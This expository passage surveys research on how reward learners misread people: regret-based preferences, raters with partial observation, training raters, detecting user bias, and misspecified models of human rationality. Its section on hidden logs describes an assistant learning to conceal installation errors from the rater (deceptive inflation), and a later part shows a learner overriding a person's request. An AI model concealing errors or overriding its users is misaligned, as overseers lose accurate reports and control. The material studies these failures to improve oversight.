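Some comparisons look like errors only because the learner has misunderstood what the rater was judging. Researchers first developed RLHF for tasks such as controlling a simulated robot, where raters compare short clips of behaviour. The standard model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, here the value lost through the decisions in the clip. When nothing is left to chance,

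regret = value of the start − (rewards in the clip + value of the end)

where the value of a position is the total reward that the best decisions from there would earn.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a walker starts five steps from her goal, so the value of her starting point is −5. In the first clip she takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second she takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that raters will be evenly split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that raters will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time. Another of the paper's examples compares a car speeding towards a brick wall, in a clip that stops just before the crash, with a car that scrapes the wall while escaping. The first car has the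 higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened to it yet.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, it will infer that a step towards the goal is 2 units more rewarding in itself than a step away. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences of this kind of error. They could be serious in the example, because comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences in reward. The learner might assign 2 to a step forward and 0 to a step back, and the best policy under those rewards would be to pace back and forth for ever without reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the best policies, while comparisons based on summed reward may not.

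When outcomes depend on chance, it also matters whether a rater judges outcomes or decisions. Suppose a gamble pays a prize half the time and otherwise loses 10, and declining it pays 0. A perfectly consistent rater who judges outcomes will rank winning first, declining second and losing third, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her comparisons cannot show whether the gamble is worth taking. A rater who judges decisions will rank the gamble above declining if the prize is 11 and below declining if it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

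Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from people who watched clips of a delivery game. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and led to policies that performed better under the game's true reward function. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which becomes less plausible when tasks are too hard for raters to do themselves.

The two models agree when both clips start from the same state, involve no randomness and end the task. A single answer to a single question meets these conditions, so the change would have little effect on a language model trained on such answers. It should matter more in long conversations where, for example, asking what the user means before answering may be the best thing a model can do, even though it achieves nothing immediately.

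### What the rater saw

A rater who judges sensibly may still mislead the learner if she doesn't see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0 to her, a failed one with a visible error −3, and a failed one with a hidden error −4. When the log is clean, she thinks the assistant hid an error with 10 per cent probability and skipped the installation with 90 per cent probability. A clean log is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 to her, and with β = 1 she prefers it to a visible error 93 per cent of the time.

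Standard RLHF assumes that the rater knew what had happened. When the clean log came from a hidden error, it scores hiding an error 2.6 units above showing it, although the rater considers hiding it 1 unit worse. This is the curse of knowledge again, because the learner assumes the rater could see what only the assistant could see. The assistant would learn honesty only from a rater who suspected concealment more than 75 per cent of the time.

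Excessive suspicion causes a different problem. Some installations print nothing when they succeed, and a rater who takes no output to mean failure will reward the assistant for producing long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Their proof assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened. Under that assumption, if training on her judgements leads to a policy that is not truly the best, the policy must show at least one of these problems compared with a truly best policy that her judgements would rule out.

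Their correction puts the rater's beliefs into the choice model:

P(A preferred) = σ(β × (expected reward given what she saw of A − expected reward given what she saw of B))

If the learner has her estimate of the chance of concealment (10 per cent), and has learned from other comparisons that she values skipping at 0 and a visible error at −3, it can infer from her choices that she values a hidden error at −4. But because she considers concealment so unlikely, misjudging the value of a clean log by 0.1 changes the inferred value of a hidden error by 1.

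Sometimes even perfect knowledge of a rater's beliefs is not enough to infer her reward function. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her comparisons depend only on their average value. Adding 10 to the value of the case where the assistant was set to hide errors, and subtracting 10 from the other, leaves every comparison unchanged but gives the assistant a strong reason to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, two reward functions produce the same comparisons exactly when, apart from a constant, the differences between them cancel out under the rater's beliefs for everything she could see.

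They tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons had left the reward function ambiguous.

The main practical difficulty is finding out what raters believe. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what the rater expects about the features she cares about, such as whether the program works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses the same problem. If no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only limited errors in the inferred rewards. A designer could also reduce the guesswork by paying for a few evaluations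 in which the rater sees everything.

### Changing how raters judge

A designer can keep the preference model as it is and try to get raters to judge the way it assumes they do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of getting people to judge by summed reward or by regret. Participants first learned the scoring of a delivery game, in which each move lost a point, each coin earned a point and reaching the destination earned 50. They then compared pairs of routes.

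Some participants saw each route's summed reward or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these figures and practised judging by it. A third set received no such help. Instead of asking them "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage judging by summed reward, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage judging by regret. The table shows whether people's choices moved significantly towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

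| Change | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| A different question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing the figure is only a proof of concept, because the designer would already need to know the reward function. Training is more practical, but participants who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate in the new game. They also had less room to improve, because people judge more by regret than by summed reward even without instruction. The wording of the question had unpredictable effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping that they would judge partly by the outcome. The only significant shift was towards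 regret, which does not take luck into account.

Reward functions were usually better when raters conformed more closely to the model they were trained to follow, with one exception. People trained to judge by summed reward in the original game did so reliably, but the reward functions learned from their comparisons performed worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity that Knox and colleagues had found in summed reward. Training raters to match a model is therefore of little use if the model leaves out information needed to learn the reward function.

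The training could alter the preference itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences and leave the underlying reward function alone. This claim is easy to defend in their experiments, because they taught everyone the reward function and could check the choices against it. A rater who compares two answers about a family quarrel has no assigned reward function. If a company trains her to look for good decision-making, she may come to value a cautious answer that she would otherwise have disliked, and the company has no independent record of what she valued before.

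The objection has merit, but there is also no uninfluenced preference to compare against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that raters change their judgements when they think a machine will learn from them, and interpret the same instructions differently. They conclude that ratings are better understood as answers to a survey than as observations of stable preferences. On that view, asking "Which do you prefer?" also influences the answer. A company could at least word the question in several ways, train a model on each set of answers, and check which model the raters are content with after using it for a month.

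### Testing for a bias by intervening

Assistants also learn from users, who choose among suggestions and see the results. In *From Observation to Intervention*, published this month, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when a machine that sees only the users' choices could tell that a user is biased.

In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, and each pick succeeds or fails. She keeps an estimate of each option's success rate. Every time, she draws a plausible rate for each option from her current beliefs and picks the highest. One kind of user has a static bias, which means that she sees a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to her to succeed with probability

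ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, u is 0.75, v is 0.15, and four options succeed 20, 50, 60 and 35 per cent of the time, but to the biased user these rates seem to be 27, 45, 51 and 36 per cent. An unbiased user whose options really had those perceived rates would behave identically if she started with the same beliefs. They prove this for any number of choices. Their classifiers, given up to 800 choices, were right half the time, no better than guessing.

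How much this matters depends on the bias. In the example, the user still ranks the options correctly, so a machine that treated her choices as accurate would misestimate only how far apart the options are. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the ranking reverses, and she prefers an option that succeeds 20 per cent of the time to one that succeeds 60 per cent. A machine that also had data on the real outcomes could detect either bias.

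The other kind of user has confirmation bias. The more she trusts an option, the more likely she is to see its failures as successes, so she can keep choosing a poor option forever. In one simulation, such users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

A machine can expose this bias by making the trusted option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user notices and switches, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations where the bias was strong and users initially expected the option to succeed about five times in six, the machine could identify the type of user with 95 per cent accuracy after 16 forced failures in a row. If users were free to switch, this took about 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only 9.6 forced failures on average. The results depend on which bias the machine is testing for.

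| | Static bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching choices only | Cannot reveal the bias | Unknown |
| Forcing failures | No help if v = 0, unmeasured otherwise | Reveals a strong bias in a user who is already confident |

Forced failures don't help against a static bias with v = 0 because biased and unbiased users both recognise every failure. All the guarantees also require the machine to have a correct model of how the user learns and of her initial beliefs.

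Biechy and colleagues also found signs of confirmation bias in a small language model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it a record of past results that made it confident in an option, then told it that the option had failed. The model still reported a success up to 35 per cent of the time. This finding is relevant to the use of language models as judges.

They tested no human users, and accept that 16 failures in a row would drive most people away. They also advise against fabricating outcomes outside the laboratory, and recommend low-stakes tests that users have agreed to, with counter-evidence that users can check. Real evidence is also preferable because failures faked by the machine don't make the option any worse, so a user who ignores them may be right.

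## Testing the model of the person and acting when it may be wrong

A designer can compare a learner's predictions with what people do later, but can't check the inferred values in the same way because nobody observes values directly. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans explain why accurate predictions are a poor substitute for that check. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models her as enjoying boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that attributes the work to her goal could get all 100 right, but if small errors about how she plans make it mispredict two days, it will look like the worse model.

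The difference matters when the machine acts, because it will face situations that the person never faced. If a shortcut to the goal appears, she will take it, but the first learner expects her to carry on with the boring work and may try to help by giving her more of it.

Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that the correct model should predict best once the predictions are detailed enough, because the way someone works usually shows that she has a goal. But they mention a case where this reasoning failed. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word had no trees built in, because the trees helped only with uncommon sentences. Understanding someone's plan may also improve only a few predictions. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that designers identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, such as the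 one for day 100, and concentrate on getting those right.

A learner that only predicts behaviour can still be better in familiar situations with plenty of data, as direct imitation was for the pedestrians on the simulated road. The advantage of a model with goals is that it can make predictions about the shortcut.

### Where the errors come from

Steinhardt and Evans describe three things that a learner can get wrong about a person.

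- What she could do. If the learner thinks she had an option that she didn't have, it may infer that she dislikes that option. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, software that labels actions in videos will record a punch, and the learner will treat it as a choice. More videos won't correct this, because they don't show what happened in his mind.

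- What she knew. As with the bakery behind an unlocked door, ignorance can look like a preference. Someone who takes a useless drug may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. A woman who keeps forgetting her password may appear to enjoy resetting it.

- What she was planning. Companies mostly have short records of many people, which rarely show a plan from start to finish. Those with long records see only what people do online. They may know that a student read her course notes every evening, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship.

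Better data would reduce all of these errors except the last one in the essay. In that example, Bob is a smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. People who know something about addiction may still conclude that he doesn't value it, and Steinhardt and Evans would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. The conclusion that he doesn't value smoking rests on a normative assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies it must.

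### Which errors are harmless

No model of a person will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know which errors she can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023) define robustness to such errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner picks a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its model of the person were correct. The model is robust to a particular error if every reward function the learner could pick is equivalent to the true one. The model must also lead to an equivalent reward function when there is no error, and be able to account for whatever the person does.

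They consider two standards of equivalence. The looser one requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

| Learner's assumption | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
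|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the assumption is true |
| The person is noisily rational | Any that leave the best action the most likely one in every situation | A wrong β only |

The first assumption is fragile because the learner takes even a single slip for a wish. Noisy rationality tolerates a wrong β because, as with the cake, the data determine only the product of β and the reward. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect her choices,

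inferred reward = (true β / assumed β) × true reward

If every reward is too large or too small by the same factor, the value of every policy is off by that factor too, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

This requires β to be the same everywhere. If someone is careful at one junction and careless at the next, the factor differs between the junctions and the learner may misrank some policies. It will still find the best policy, because the person's best action is still their most common one at both junctions. The woman who wants salad but takes the cake at eye level doesn't meet even this looser condition, because her most common action is not the best one for her.

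A wrong scale does harm when a machine has to trade a person's reward against something else, such as another person's reward. Suppose one slice of cake is left. Erin values it 1 unit above salad and has a β of 2, while Faye values it 2 units above salad and has a β of 0.5. Erin picks cake 88 per cent of the time and Faye 73 per cent. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for both infers that Erin values cake 2 units above salad and Faye only 1. It ranks the two foods correctly for each woman but gives the slice to Erin, who cares less about it. Even if the learner used the right β for each, its designer would have to assume that a unit means the same for both women.

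### Small errors with large effects

Noisy rationality can fail both standards if the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor or the effects of actions. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slight error of this kind would do only slight damage. Their next paper on the subject, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this is not guaranteed.

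The paper measures how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Suppose a woman values cake at 2, salad at 1 and soup at 0, and the learner swaps the values of salad and soup. The distance is then 0.5. A machine that used the learner's values to choose between salad and soup for her would pick soup, losing 1 of the 2 units between her best and worst meals. In general, a small distance guarantees that a machine using the wrong reward function can't lose much, and a large one means that in some choice it would lose a lot.

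Any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. Suppose a woman can walk to work directly or through a park. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.89. It then can't distinguish her true reward function from one that also gives her 89 for entering the park and takes away 100 when she leaves it a step later, because 89 − 0.89 × 100 = 0. At her real discount factor, these changes make the park worth 1 less than it should be, because 89 − 0.90 × 100 = −1. Making the figures a thousand times larger raises the error to 1,000, and with large enough figures, a machine that planned for her with the right discount factor would avoid the park however much she liked it.

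Errors about the effects of actions cause similar problems. Suppose a woman on an icy square tries to step right. She moves straight to the right a third of the time and drifts to one side or the other the rest of the time. One possible reward function gives her 1 unit for every attempt. Another takes away 1 when she goes straight and gives her 2 when she drifts. Both average 1 unit per attempt, so she would behave the same way under either. On dry ground, where she always goes straight, stepping right would gain her 1 unit under the first and lose her 1 under the second. A machine that learned her values on ice and helped her on dry ground could therefore send her the wrong way.

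Small errors in the observed behaviour are even worse in theory. Someone who picks cake 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Excluding people with weak preferences doesn't solve this, because a reward function can contain large rewards that cancel out, as in the park, leaving only a tiny preference.

These are worst cases, and a single strange reward function is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate say that a designer might avoid some of them by considering only plausible reward functions, provided that the true one is among them. Excluding enormous rewards for entering a park seems safe, but large sacrifices followed by large benefits are common in life. Someone who trains for ten years to earn a reward of 100 values it at 35 at the start if her discount factor is 0.90, and at 31 if it is 0.89.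 If she values the training itself at −33, a learner that mistakes one discount factor for the other will misjudge whether the career is worthwhile for her.

### When a better model gives better values

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure a model's error by its divergence from the person, which is the average of ln(true probability of her action / probability the model gives it). The divergence is 0 for a perfect model.

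They begin with a case where a tiny divergence produces a huge error. A person can turn a dial to any setting from 0 to 1. She is noisily rational, except that if she strongly prefers low settings, she is a billion times more likely than noisy rationality predicts to choose from an extremely narrow band at the top. If the band is a trillionth wide, she will land in it less than once in a thousand tries, so noisy rationality describes her almost perfectly. But if a learner sees only one choice and it falls in that band, the learner will infer that she likes high settings. They prove that a similar case exists for any set of observations in any task with continuous actions. They think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions the learner happened to see.

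Their main theorem excludes such quirks and gives a limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The number c measures how sharply the evidence points to one reward. The log probability of each action, plotted against the possible rewards, must curve downwards by at least c everywhere. If this holds for both the person and the model, halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

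How useful the limit is depends on c. When a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses between two foods, c is 0.105 if their values differ by at most 2, and 0.0066 if they can differ by 5. The limit multiplies the divergence by 19 in the first case and about 300 in the second. Someone who almost never picks the worse food reveals little about how much better the other is, so even a small error in the model can greatly change the inferred values.

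The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person go up is then evidence for two separate ranges of reward.

The theorem covers a slightly wrong discount factor, for which Skalse and Abate found no guarantee. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data, which excludes the trick with the park. They also measure error by the squared distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this can mislead, since preferring cake by 0.01 and preferring salad by 0.01 are close on that measure but are opposite preferences.

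Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in three small grids. A simulated person could head for a distant goal past squares of lava or settle for a nearer reward of 1, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. They also ran tests in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some players misjudged their engines, and others were still learning the game. In all of these tests, the error in the inferred reward was small when the divergence was small.

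Finally, the researchers recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started the learner with a nearly optimal model of the player, then gradually mixed in the network that imitated people. The closer the model came to the human players, the more accurately the learner inferred the position of the landing pad.

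This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The learner had only one number to infer, which left little room for rewards that cancel out. The researchers also improved the model by mixing in the right answer, so every change made it more accurate. A designer who adds a bias to her model doesn't know whether she has made it more accurate. This matters because Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of people's biases did far more harm to inference than the biases themselves.

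### People who teach and people who merely act

A learner can also misunderstand why the person acts as she does. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who pursues what she wants, from a pedagogic one, who chooses actions that will teach the learner what she wants. Suppose a machine doesn't know whether people may walk on the grass. Both people keep to the pavement if the grass is forbidden. If it is allowed, the literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while the pedagogic person always uses the grass to show the machine that it is allowed.

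The learner starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. It lowers the probability to one third if it assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching. If crossing the grass later gains the learner 5 when this is allowed and loses it 1 when it is not, a one-third chance is enough to make crossing worthwhile. The table shows the learner's average gain.

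| | Person is literal | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Learner assumes she is literal | 2 | 2 |
| Learner assumes she is teaching | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Assuming that she is teaching pays only if the chance that she really is exceeds 60 per cent.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where the person and the machine want the same outcome, mistaking a teacher for a literal person is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. A teacher adapts to the literal learner, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal learner is also the best possible partner for a literal person, so replacing it with one that expects teaching can't improve the result.

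Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed grids of coloured tiles, some of which might lose them points. Half of the instructions mentioned only the participant's own score. The others added that a learner would watch and that its score would count too, and people who read these often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to make their meaning clear. The literal learner inferred the rewards better than the pedagogic learner, even from people who were trying to teach. This happened although the pedagogic model had been fitted to such people and predicted their behaviour fairly well. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach and that this variation hurts the pedagogic learner more. Letting the learner estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They also show that a model that predicts people's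 behaviour better can be worse for inferring their rewards.

### A test procedure

Together, these results suggest four tests for a model of a person. Calibration on simulated people can't replace these tests, because the simulated people share the model's mistakes.

1. Predict new kinds of situation. Holding back some of the 99 boring days would tell the designer nothing, because both models predict them. She should hold back situations that differ in something the models treat differently, such as whether there is a shortcut or which food is at eye level.

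2. Refit the data under rival models and compare the values they infer, as well as the fit. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work costs her 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. She waits until the last day. One model assumes that she is optimal apart from noise, and the other allows for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the first is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the work costs. When she finally writes the paper, it puts her behaviour down to noise and returns almost to its starting estimate. The second never becomes confident that she doesn't care. A designer who saw the two models disagree on day six would know that the conclusion came from the assumption about discounting. The sudden reversal on day nine is another warning sign.

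3. Look for rewards that seem odd to people. The designer can list the inferred rewards in plain words and show them to the person or someone who knows her. A love of resetting passwords or a huge reward for entering a park would stand out. Skalse and Abate also recommend examining learned reward functions carefully. This test catches strange errors better than plausible ones, since nobody would be surprised to hear that a woman likes cake.

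4. Check choices that the person later regrets. If the learner says she got what she wanted and she says she didn't, one of them is wrong. She may only be regretting bad luck, so it is better to ask whether she would choose the same again knowing only what she knew then. Steinhardt and Evans mention a related idea, that people's choices reflect their values better when they have had time to think, taken advice or tried out the options. The designer could check whether the inferred values predict those choices better than hasty ones. Both versions rely on a normative assumption about which of a person's judgements to trust, and Bob may never regret smoking.

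A model that fails any of these tests needs more work, but passing them all doesn't guarantee that it is right, and the machine has to act despite that uncertainty.

### Acting on several models

Keeping several models of the person prevents the learner from becoming too sure of any one of them. Suppose it has watched the woman in the canteen pick cake at 88 of 100 lunches, always with the cake at eye level. If it considers only noisy rationality with β = 1, and starts with even odds that she prefers cake by 2 units or salad by 2, it ends up with odds of about 10⁶⁶ to 1 in favour of cake. Suppose it also gives a 1 per cent starting probability to a third hypothesis, that she prefers salad by 2 but eye level adds 4 to the appeal of the cake. This explains the lunches as well as a preference for cake does, so its probability rises to about 2 per cent, which leaves the learner with a much more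 sensible level of doubt.

The machine can use this doubt to decide whether to ask her. If she can give a reliable answer, asking is worthwhile when

probability of being wrong × loss if wrong > cost of asking

Ordering the wrong lunch loses 2 units, so asking about one lunch is worth 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 units. If interrupting her loses 0.1 units, the machine should order without asking. Before it places a standing order for 200 lunches, asking is worth about 8 units, so it should ask.

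The learner could also look for a situation in which the models predict different choices. If the canteen puts the salad at eye level and she takes it four times in a row, the probability that she has the bias rises from 2 to 99 per cent.

Averaging over models brings back the problem of scale. Suppose she prefers cake by 2 units under one model, and salad by 20 under another that assumes a β ten times lower. If both models are equally likely, the average favours salad by 9, mostly because the second model assumes she chooses more carelessly. The machine has to put the models on a common scale before it can average them, as it did with Erin and Faye, and the data don't determine how.

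When the machine is still unsure and can't ask, it should prefer actions it can undo. It could order lunch for today and wait to set up a standing order. Skalse and Abate point to planning methods that allow for a mistaken reward function, several of which try to limit side effects. But waiting can be irreversible too. If a machine puts off Alice's paper because it isn't sure she wants to finish it, the deadline will pass.

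### Why deferring to the person can fail

The machine's model of the person matters even when she can object, because whether the machine defers depends on how it interprets her objection. If it treats everything she says as evidence about her reward function, it will weigh the objection with the same model it uses for everything else.

Suppose the learner that considered only noisy rationality is about to order cake, and the woman says, "Salad, please." According to its model, someone who prefers cake says this 12 per cent of the time. The request therefore cuts the odds in favour of cake by a factor of about 7, from 10⁶⁶ to 1 to roughly 10⁶⁵ to 1, and the learner still orders cake. She would have to ask for salad 76 times in a row to bring the odds to even. Because the odds are so extreme, the learner puts practically no value on her answer and would never have asked her.

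The learner would do better with the eye-level hypothesis included, but only because the designer had thought of that bias. A more general precaution is to reserve some probability for every model on the list being wrong, and to have the learner ask or wait when the person does something very unlikely under all of them. The designer has to choose how much to reserve, because with too little the learner will override people and with too much it will keep interrupting them.

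She could instead make some instructions binding, so that the machine obeys them whatever it has inferred. This protects the woman who asks for salad. But if the woman who set out for the salad bar passes the donut shop and asks for a donut, the machine will buy her one. She could reduce that problem by deciding at home which of her later instructions should count. Binding instructions don't help with anything she doesn't notice, such as an error message the machine has hidden from her.

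An instruction to stop is the easiest kind to make binding, because stopping usually only causes a delay. Stopping can be dangerous in some cases, such as when a car is overtaking, so the designer has to decide in advance what stopping safely means in those cases.
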